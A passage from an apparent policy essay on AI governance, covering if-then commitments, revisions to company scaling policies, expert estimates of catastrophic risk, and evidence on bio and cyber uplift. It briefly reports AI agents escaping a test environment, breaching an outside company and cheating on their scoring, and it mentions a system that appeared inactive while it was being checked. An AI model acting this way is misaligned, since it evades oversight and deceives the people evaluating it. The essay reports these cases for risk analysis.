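A government that can regulate AI easily may do so too soon. Winter and Bullock compare this to giving regulators a hammer, which makes them start to see nails. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) says he can't promise that officials will never abuse the new powers. But he argues that companies might still prefer a capable regulator, because without one, a sudden public demand for action could produce clumsy rules.

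Flexibility can also weaken democratic control. An agency can update its rules faster than a legislature can, partly because fewer people have a say. Winter and Bullock would limit what legislatures delegate and strengthen legislative oversight. They add that an unprepared government might respond to a crisis much less democratically, for example by secretly taking over AI development.

They leave out wider emergency powers because governments could deliberately abuse them. Their example is a dispute in which, they say, the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need those same powers, such as the power to force a company to modify a model, in a real emergency. Information and expertise are harder to misuse than emergency powers, but also less useful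 on their own. A government could prove that a model was dangerous but have no legal power to stop its release.

Others would rely on private bodies to regulate AI companies. Winter and Bullock see a large role for these bodies but note that even the best-known proposals need a competent government office to license and supervise the private regulators. A private consortium also can't force a company to obey its standards when billions of dollars are at stake.

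They say much less about when a government should use the power it has built up, beyond referring to intolerable risks to public safety or national security. Officials who agree on all the preparations could therefore still disagree about whether to restrict a particular model.

### If-then commitments

One way to settle that question is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger which response. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model shows a specified capability, its release will wait until specified safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

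The main example in the Carnegie Endowment paper is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. In this example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

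If a model has this capability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing development when a model gets close to the tripwire.

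People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect strict safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to do little more than run tests. But they have to agree on the tripwire, and that the safeguards are worth the burden once a model crosses it. Karnofsky assumes the second point for the sake of the example.

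Testing for the tripwire is difficult. The ideal experiment would measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with the model than with other available means. Researchers cannot run that experiment, because it would require novices to try to make and release a weapon, one group with the model's help and another without it. They could use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty instead, but such trials are slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of the model in an online chat to learn which steps novices find hardest.

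In 2024 most developers relied on much easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is very unlikely to be able to replace an expert, but the developer learns little from a good score, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. Results can also understate a model's ability, if it would perform better with different prompts or extra tools, or overstate it, if the model does well only because it has memorised similar problems. Karnofsky therefore recommends leaving a margin, so that the safeguards come into force before a model clearly has the capability.

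In a follow-up paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", a test about as hard as the dangerous task itself. For instance, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test would be expensive to run, but passing it would be meaningful evidence that the model has the dangerous capability.

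Open-weight models need a stricter commitment, because anyone can remove their safeguards. A developer could promise never to publish the weights of a model that crosses the tripwire. Karnofsky leaves open whether this would be wise, since some risks may justify protecting a company's own model but may not justify giving up the benefits of open release. He also accepts that if-then commitments suit large, sudden dangers better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and that the worst risk may be one that nobody has set a tripwire for.

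### Company frameworks and precautionary safeguards

By 2024 three leading developers had adopted frameworks of this kind. OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in several fields. It promised to deploy only models rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and to continue developing only those rated high or below. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" but decided case by case which safeguards each level required. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model that could substantially help people cause catastrophic harm, for example with biological weapons, would need ASL-3 safeguards.

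The developers soon found they could not tell whether a model had crossed such a line. Anthropic reports that its models began passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

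Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. They include classifiers, programs that scan for and block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers. OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. It did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

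The release example shows why this can be sensible. Suppose, with invented figures, that classifiers reduce the good outcome of a general release from 100 units to 97, because they sometimes block honest users, and reduce the loss in the bad outcome from 1,000 to 300. They are then worth using if p is above about 0.4%. Restricting the model to vetted users, which gives up much more of the benefit, makes sense only above 5.9% if the alternative is release without safeguards. A developer can therefore justify a less restrictive safeguard with much weaker evidence than a more restrictive one would need, without knowing whether the model has crossed the tripwire. According to Anthropic, the burden of the ASL-3 safeguards turned out to be acceptable.

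But this kind of precaution makes the tripwire less useful to everyone else. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its uncertainty weakened its public case. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* complains that no clean public measurement shows when models began to give novices real uplift, and that companies neglect chemical weapons.

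*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* goes further, suggesting that people writing such commitments in 2020 might well have promised to pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close, so the essay concludes that developers should pause now. It fairly warns that people easily get used to dangers that once alarmed them. But an old commitment may also have set the wrong condition for pausing, and Karnofsky warned that the commitments of 2024 might come to look misguided or irrelevant. However, a company under commercial pressure will find it convenient to conclude that its old conditions were wrong.

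### Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. The October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 24, 2026) makes the pledge conditional. The pledge applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. As long as Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it promises to delay its own until there is a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good safeguards,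 it promises to delay until its own are at least as good. Otherwise it makes no promise to delay, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's reason is that one company's pause may achieve little if others continue. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. In the release example with p at 10%, release is worth −10 units and restriction 31. If two developers have the same model, society is 41 units better off when both restrict it than when both release it. But if either releases it, attackers get the capability anyway, so a developer that expects its rival to release gains little by holding back, and if both expect this, both will release. The argument for a conditional pledge is therefore sound for one company, but the pledge doesn't remove the danger they all face. Anthropic concludes that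 outside bodies will probably have to govern all the relevant developers.

The new policy now requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to set public safety goals, though Anthropic doesn't treat those goals as binding. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, but this gives outsiders much less assurance than a promise to pause would.

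Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because of heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic did change the policy openly, and says it did so before reaching the levels at which the old requirements would have become very hard to meet. But those were exactly the levels for which people wanted the pledge. Karnofsky had suggested in 2024 that early commitments include an escape clause for when a less careful rival was close to building a better model. The new policy goes further, because the promise now applies only if Anthropic has evidence about its rivals.

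Testing is also less valuable if a company may drop its pledge to act on the results. In the release example at p = 4%, if the developer acts on a perfect test's findings of danger only half the time, the expected value is 70 units, the same as for a test that misses half of the dangerous cases.

### Whether the thresholds moved

Critics also accuse AI companies of moving their thresholds when models approach them. Anthropic's record of its own changes partly supports the charge:

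| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate autonomously now prompts more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development | Stricter |
| October 2024 | Interval for full evaluations goes from three months to six | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter |
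| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

The May 2025 change looks the most awkward because Anthropic made it in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around the model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights. That may be right, but the company could have made this argument a year earlier, when it would have been easier to believe. However, the change concerned how well Anthropic had to protect a model and did not alter the capability that triggered the protection.

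The clearest case of a weakened capability threshold is autonomous replication. Anthropic said that it had chosen the original threshold while it was still learning about the threats, and that models at that level didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. For the threshold it revised in May 2026, it said only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The changes show that Anthropic often loosened what a threshold required and judged for itself whether its reasons were good enough, though they don't show that it raised a threshold each time a model came near it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, was the fifth version in less than five months.

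Some of these revisions followed problems with testing. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting small failures, but outsiders had no independent way to check whether it had missed larger ones.

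### Making the commitments binding

A law can penalize a company for abandoning its commitments, but only if it covers what the company committed to. Company frameworks have been a foundation for the main laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). Winter and Bullock describe the two state laws as mainly requiring developers to publish a safety plan much like those the leading companies had already produced voluntarily. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

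The EU asks for more detail. Under the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, a developer writes a safety and security framework, and then a report on how each model complies with it. In some cases it has to send these documents to the European AI Office, which regulates general-purpose models. The office can also update much of the definition of a model with "systemic risk" to account for cheaper training methods. It has less freedom to change what counts as a new model, and developers are often unsure whether modifying an existing model creates a new set of duties.

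Publishing a company's plan helps outsiders notice when the company weakens it, as they did with Anthropic's, but doesn't ensure that the plan was adequate to begin with. Winter and Bullock would therefore add independent auditors to judge whether the plan deals with the risks and whether the company follows it. Karnofsky also expected voluntary commitments to need outside auditors and, in time, regulation. In 2024 he thought that in about two years regulators might have practices mature enough to write into law, but Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that the tests, at least, were not ready by then.

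## How likely catastrophic harm from AI is, and how well anyone can tell

A law that requires developers to test their models also has to specify how much danger is too much, so its drafters need some idea of how likely serious harm is. People who think nobody can estimate that probability have a reason to prefer maximin to cost-benefit analysis or risk-weighting. They may be right about human extinction but wrong about computer crime, because the evidence about the two harms differs a great deal.

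### The argument that extinction estimates are guesses

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by deriving it from a theory, or by asking for trust in their judgement. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate how likely developers are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

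A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help researchers estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology. Some forecasters assume that an AI system as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that were true, they could not infer from it whether people could control the system.

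The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median forecaster put it at 0.38%, and three quarters of the forecasters were at 1% or below. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

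Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record, which would normally help to choose between such people, cannot expose a habit of overstating the probability of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under the logarithmic score, which rewards people for assigning a high probability to what then happens, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better. The two differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and on those their scores differ by something like 0.01, so the average gap is about 0.0001. Random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so reducing it to the size of that gap takes roughly 1/0.0001², or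 100 million, forecasts.

This calculation assumes that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the random variation would affect both scores equally and cancel out. With the other assumptions unchanged, about 100,000 shared questions would then be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. A large tournament on rare events could therefore reveal the habit. The difficulty about past cases is more serious, because someone who forecasts rare bank failures well may have no skill at forecasting extinction, and nobody could score an extinction forecast that came true.

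Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to aim high. They discuss biases that would make the estimates too low much less, because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict AI. That view concerns legitimate government, and it doesn't make the estimates more likely to be too high than too low.

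They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of these estimates, and should prefer policies that help across a wide range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one. They add that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected in a comment under the essay that this is also a confident claim about something unprecedented. Another reader noted that regulators need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom doesn't show. Both comments seem right. The essay gives good reasons to distrust any particular estimate of extinction risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

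### Whether precedents help

Tokson, who used expert estimates in his case for maximin, replies that experts judge extinction risk the way people judge any uncertain event, by looking at earlier events that resemble parts of it. Besides the precedents described earlier, he mentions a system that had to sort data quickly but deleted the data instead, and another that learned to appear inactive while researchers were checking it. He also notes that employees and companies often depart from the aims of the people they work for, and that other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate since humans came to dominate the Earth. He accepts that none of these cases closely matches an AI catastrophe, but says the same is true of any new event.

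The precedents are better evidence that each step can happen than of how often it would. If they justified a probability between 10% and 90% for each of Tokson's three steps, given that the earlier steps had happened, multiplying the probabilities would put the risk of extinction between 0.1% and 73%. Even a range of 30% to 70% for each step would put the risk between about 3% and 34%. Dividing the scenario into steps helps people find where they disagree, but it doesn't produce a figure precise enough to compare with the benefits of a new model.

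### What expert surveys show

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

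Estimates vary widely around the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers to this question in one large survey of AI researchers ranged from 0% to 100%. The paper also reports asking 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. Having the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. Since models learn from text that probably includes published surveys, their agreement with the experts is weak evidence that the experts are right.

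Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts' third survey, in 2023, framed the question about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question got similar answers that year, with a median of 10% on one and 5% overall. It also reports that 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the last page, so pessimists can't have dominated merely because optimists quit partway. But researchers who never started the survey may differ from those who did. In 2024, only about one in ten of those invited replied, and 51% of those who did gave a figure of 10% or more. If nobody else would have done so, the share among all invited researchers is about 5%. That is an extreme assumption, but the survey alone cannot rule it out. The sample probably also includes too few researchers from frontier AI companies, which now publish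 less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find participants.

The answers to some questions depend heavily on wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the even chance at 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports similar framing effects elsewhere. It also reports that a small set of past predictions tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made.

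More of these researchers worry about misuse than about uncontrolled AI. According to Portfolio, around 70% thought that dangerous groups gaining access to powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. Those who took the risks seriously also disagreed about what to do. When asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster one and 34% a slower one.

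The most alarming figures come from individuals. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because these estimates cover different periods and conditions, averaging them would not be meaningful.

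Irving was speaking in an interview series by Palisade Research, a non-profit. As SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports, Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety team members are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed people sincerely hold these views, but not good evidence of how many do.

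Panels that answer more precise questions tend to give lower figures for the worst outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
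|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The same panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Finding out which experts were right would remove only part of the uncertainty.

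Another panel was much more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Participants saw one another's reasons after each round and could revise their answers. The panel gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies continued as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical safeguards, the panel still put five of the risks above 10%.

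These figures are hard to reconcile with those of the Forecasting Research Institute. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and seems to have put about a quarter of that probability before 2031. That makes roughly 16% by 2031 for any such event. The panel of Saeri and colleagues gave a higher figure to one type of risk alone, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. Part of the difference may be that Saeri and colleagues reported means instead of medians and counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy. Their 18 risks also can't be treated as separate, because the categories overlap. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as experts' beliefs, not calibrated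 frequencies.

More debate probably won't settle the question soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics and people worried about AI discussed their disagreement at length, and neither group moved far. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points, and the researchers expected one of the best short-term test questions to close about one point of that gap. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for evidence before restricting AI to prevent extinction, because the next few years may not produce evidence that changes many minds. The groups were closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

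### Writing scenarios and pricing them separately

Surveys cover only outcomes that someone has already thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the bigger difficulty with frontier AI is that nobody can list all the relevant outcomes, so the problem is ignorance and not just Knightian uncertainty. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to judge future risks only by what has happened before.

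They propose dividing the work between separate groups. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, then assign each story a probability and a range of losses. Officials combine the results into summary figures to help them make decisions, and the process repeats. Each round identifies some events that no one had imagined before, and a few of the imagined events will later happen.

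The mathematics comes from insurance. The simplest version assumes that catastrophes occur at random at some average rate, that their losses vary in size, and that the total loss is the sum. The expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts know of one kind of AI-assisted cyberattack, which happens once in 50 years and costs $20 billion. Its expected loss is $400 million a year. If a scenario writer thinks of another attack that would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $2 trillion, including it adds $2 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who relied only on experience would have missed five sixths of the total.

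Carpenter and colleagues want the groups to stay independent. A writer who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is badly placed to judge how likely it is, for the reasons Montgomery and Nelson gave about vivid stories. An underwriter can also lower the estimate when a detailed story requires many unlikely steps, so the method can reduce fear as well as complacency.

The method has a partial precedent in US terrorism insurance. The government asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. But the insurers in this example estimate what the attack would cost them, not how likely it is. Underwriters have long experience of damaged buildings and interrupted business, so they may well estimate the losses from an AI-assisted attack better than AI researchers can, but they have no record of such attacks from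 which to estimate the probability. Independence removes one source of bias but doesn't supply the missing data, and officials still won't know how much danger comes from events nobody has imagined. The proposal is most promising for harms that resemble known ones, such as a long power cut, and least promising for extinction.

### Biological misuse

Experiments can measure some of what survey respondents have to guess. For biological weapons, researchers want to measure uplift, which is how much AI helps an attacker. Early evidence came from planning exercises. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND study in which teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little appreciable difference. But these exercises covered only planning, and much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in laboratory work.

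In a more direct test, published in February 2026, Hong and co-authors randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt harmless laboratory tasks with either mid-2025 models or the internet alone. This is close to the safe substitute for a weapons experiment that Karnofsky had described. Among the people with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the primary endpoint, compared with 6.6% of those without. These percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the model group would have removed most of the difference.

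The trial had so few successes that it could have detected only a very large effect on the whole sequence, so its result doesn't prove that models don't help. By a rough calculation, if models had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have shown a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

Hong and co-authors also pooled the results for individual tasks, which more people completed. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either lowering or raising the chance of success. They made this estimate after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The effect could still matter because it would compound across steps. If a model made each step of a three-step procedure 1.4 times as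 likely to succeed, the whole procedure would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. At the ends of the interval, the multiplier would be about 0.4 or 18.

The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. A newer model might correct a novice's mistakes more reliably from a photograph, or supply more of the practical knowledge that experienced laboratory workers never write down. But if novices lack manual skill, it might fail for the same reasons as the older models. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

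Even an exact figure for uplift would not give the probability of an attack, because uplift multiplies whatever risk existed before. If the chance of a catastrophic attack without AI were one in 1,000 a year, the interval for a typical task would put the chance with AI between about 0.7 and 2.6 in 1,000, assuming that the whole attack scaled in the same way. If the starting figure might be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the top of the range would be more than 300 times the bottom. Nobody knows how many people would try, how many of them would fail for reasons that a model can't fix, or how far one success would spread.

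### Cyberattacks

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability more directly than its ability in biology, because a model can carry out an entire attack on an artificial network without hurting anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking control of it. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, though most of its attempts ended before the last one. In May it reported that a newer version succeeded more often.

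Long sequences like this can make progress look sudden. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each step, it would complete all 32 only about 19% of the time. With a 98% chance per step, it would complete them all 52% of the time, and with a 99% chance, 72% of the time. A small improvement in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. This is a reason to track how many steps models complete as well as how often they complete the whole sequence.

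The simulation, called a cyber range, leaves out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The institute's network had no staff actively defending it, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms that would have alerted a real company. Success there shows that a model can link many stages of an attack against a weakly defended network, but not that it could break into a well-run bank. But a criminal can try thousands of companies and needs to succeed against only a few, and many hospitals and small firms may be barely better defended than the simulated company. Developers have also released stronger models since May.

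The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in reported losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. If losses kept growing at the rate of 2022 to 2025, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, so even the forecast for rapid progress implies slower growth. The experts may have good reasons to expect this, such as better defences, but the forecast looks fairly modest given their warnings that AI favours attackers.

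The FBI's total doesn't separate crimes that used AI from those that didn't, and many victims never report the crime. The total also consists mostly of ordinary fraud and theft, which may be a poor guide to the chance of an attack that cuts off a country's electricity for weeks. An official could use these figures with some confidence to plan police budgets, but not to set p in the release example if the bad outcome is a national disaster.

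### The Hugging Face breach

A model can also attack someone without any person asking it to, and evidence about criminals is of little help in estimating how often this will happen. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to cheat on it.

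In July, agents broke out of a test and breached an outside company, with no human attacker. Nobody can now dismiss such an attack as too speculative to plan for, as a sceptic could have before. The breach also shows that a developer's own testing can be dangerous, which a rule about public release would not prevent.

The event is much weaker evidence about the models that the public uses, which have the safeguards that OpenAI switched off for the test. As Breakthrough Journal points out, the agents also faced impossible tasks with an almost unlimited computing budget. The 700 agents that joined the attack were reading one another's messages, so they are closer to a single observation than to 700 independent ones. Investigators would also need to know how often similar agents had the chance to do something like this and didn't.

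A clean record in public use would also provide only limited reassurance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer reviewed 1,000 independent sessions with a public model and found no unauthorised attack. The developer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about three sessions in 1,000 involve one. If customers ran a million sessions a day, that rate would still allow up to about 3,000 attacks a day. Developers have far more than 1,000 sessions to examine, so they could establish a much lower limit if they could recognise an attack in the records.

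### The kind of uncertainty in each case

The uncertainty about ordinary AI-assisted cybercrime is bounded. Officials have loss records, forecasts that differ by a factor of about two, and tests they can repeat on each new model. They can compare costs and benefits across the range of forecasts, and will often find that the same policy is best throughout. The risk of a cyberattack on the scale of a national disaster is more uncertain, because loss records and cyber ranges provide little evidence about it, but analysts can at least describe the stages of such an attack and estimate the damage.

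Biological misuse is closer to Knightian uncertainty. The main outcomes are known, and Hong and co-authors put loose bounds on how much mid-2025 models improved novices' performance. The number of would-be attackers, their chance of success without AI and the uplift from current models all remain unknown. Any range for the probability of a catastrophic attack would have to be so wide that, in many decisions, release would be better at the low end and restriction at the high end. More trials could narrow the estimate of uplift, but not the estimates of how many people would attempt an attack or how likely they would be to succeed without AI.

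AI agents have now been observed taking unauthorised actions, but no one knows how often this happens outside tests or how likely an incident is to grow into a catastrophe. Companies run enormous numbers of agents, so estimates of how often minor incidents occur could improve quickly if companies reported them. The chance of a severe incident would be harder to infer, because minor incidents may not resemble severe ones.

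Extinction or permanent loss of control is a case of Knightian uncertainty at best, and partly one of ignorance, because people can name the outcome but not all the ways it might come about. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international group of companies and researchers, similarly finds that misuse already does real harm while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain "insufficiently understood". Like the estimates Tokson cites, the newer surveys are probably enough to show that the threat is realistic but too rough to use in a calculation.

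## Whether restricting dual-use technologies has worked

Nobody can reliably quantify the worst AI risks, so both sides of the debate look to earlier technologies. Supporters of restriction usually cite nuclear weapons, while opponents cite cryptography or genetically modified crops. People remember these cases because something dramatic happened or because they suit an argument, and tend to forget restrictions that worked or wasted money without attracting attention. We therefore can't use a few famous cases to estimate how often restriction succeeds, but we can use them to learn what might make a technology easy or hard to control. For each case, it helps to ask what governments or scientists controlled, whether the controls held, what their drawbacks were, and whether anyone could reverse them.

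### Nuclear technology

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapon designers generally want about 90%. Reaching that level takes a large enrichment plant, and producing plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to extract it from spent fuel. Governments have therefore concentrated on controlling materials and equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, runs an inspection system called safeguards, in which its staff measure declared stocks, seal containers and install cameras. They treat 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and judge the seriousness of any missing material against that amount.

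The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards. In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Almost every state has signed, though India, Israel and Pakistan have not.

Far fewer states have obtained nuclear weapons than people once feared. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). He added that the number might reach 25 during the 1970s. According to History News Network, there were five recognised nuclear states when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and only four more countries have acquired the bomb since.

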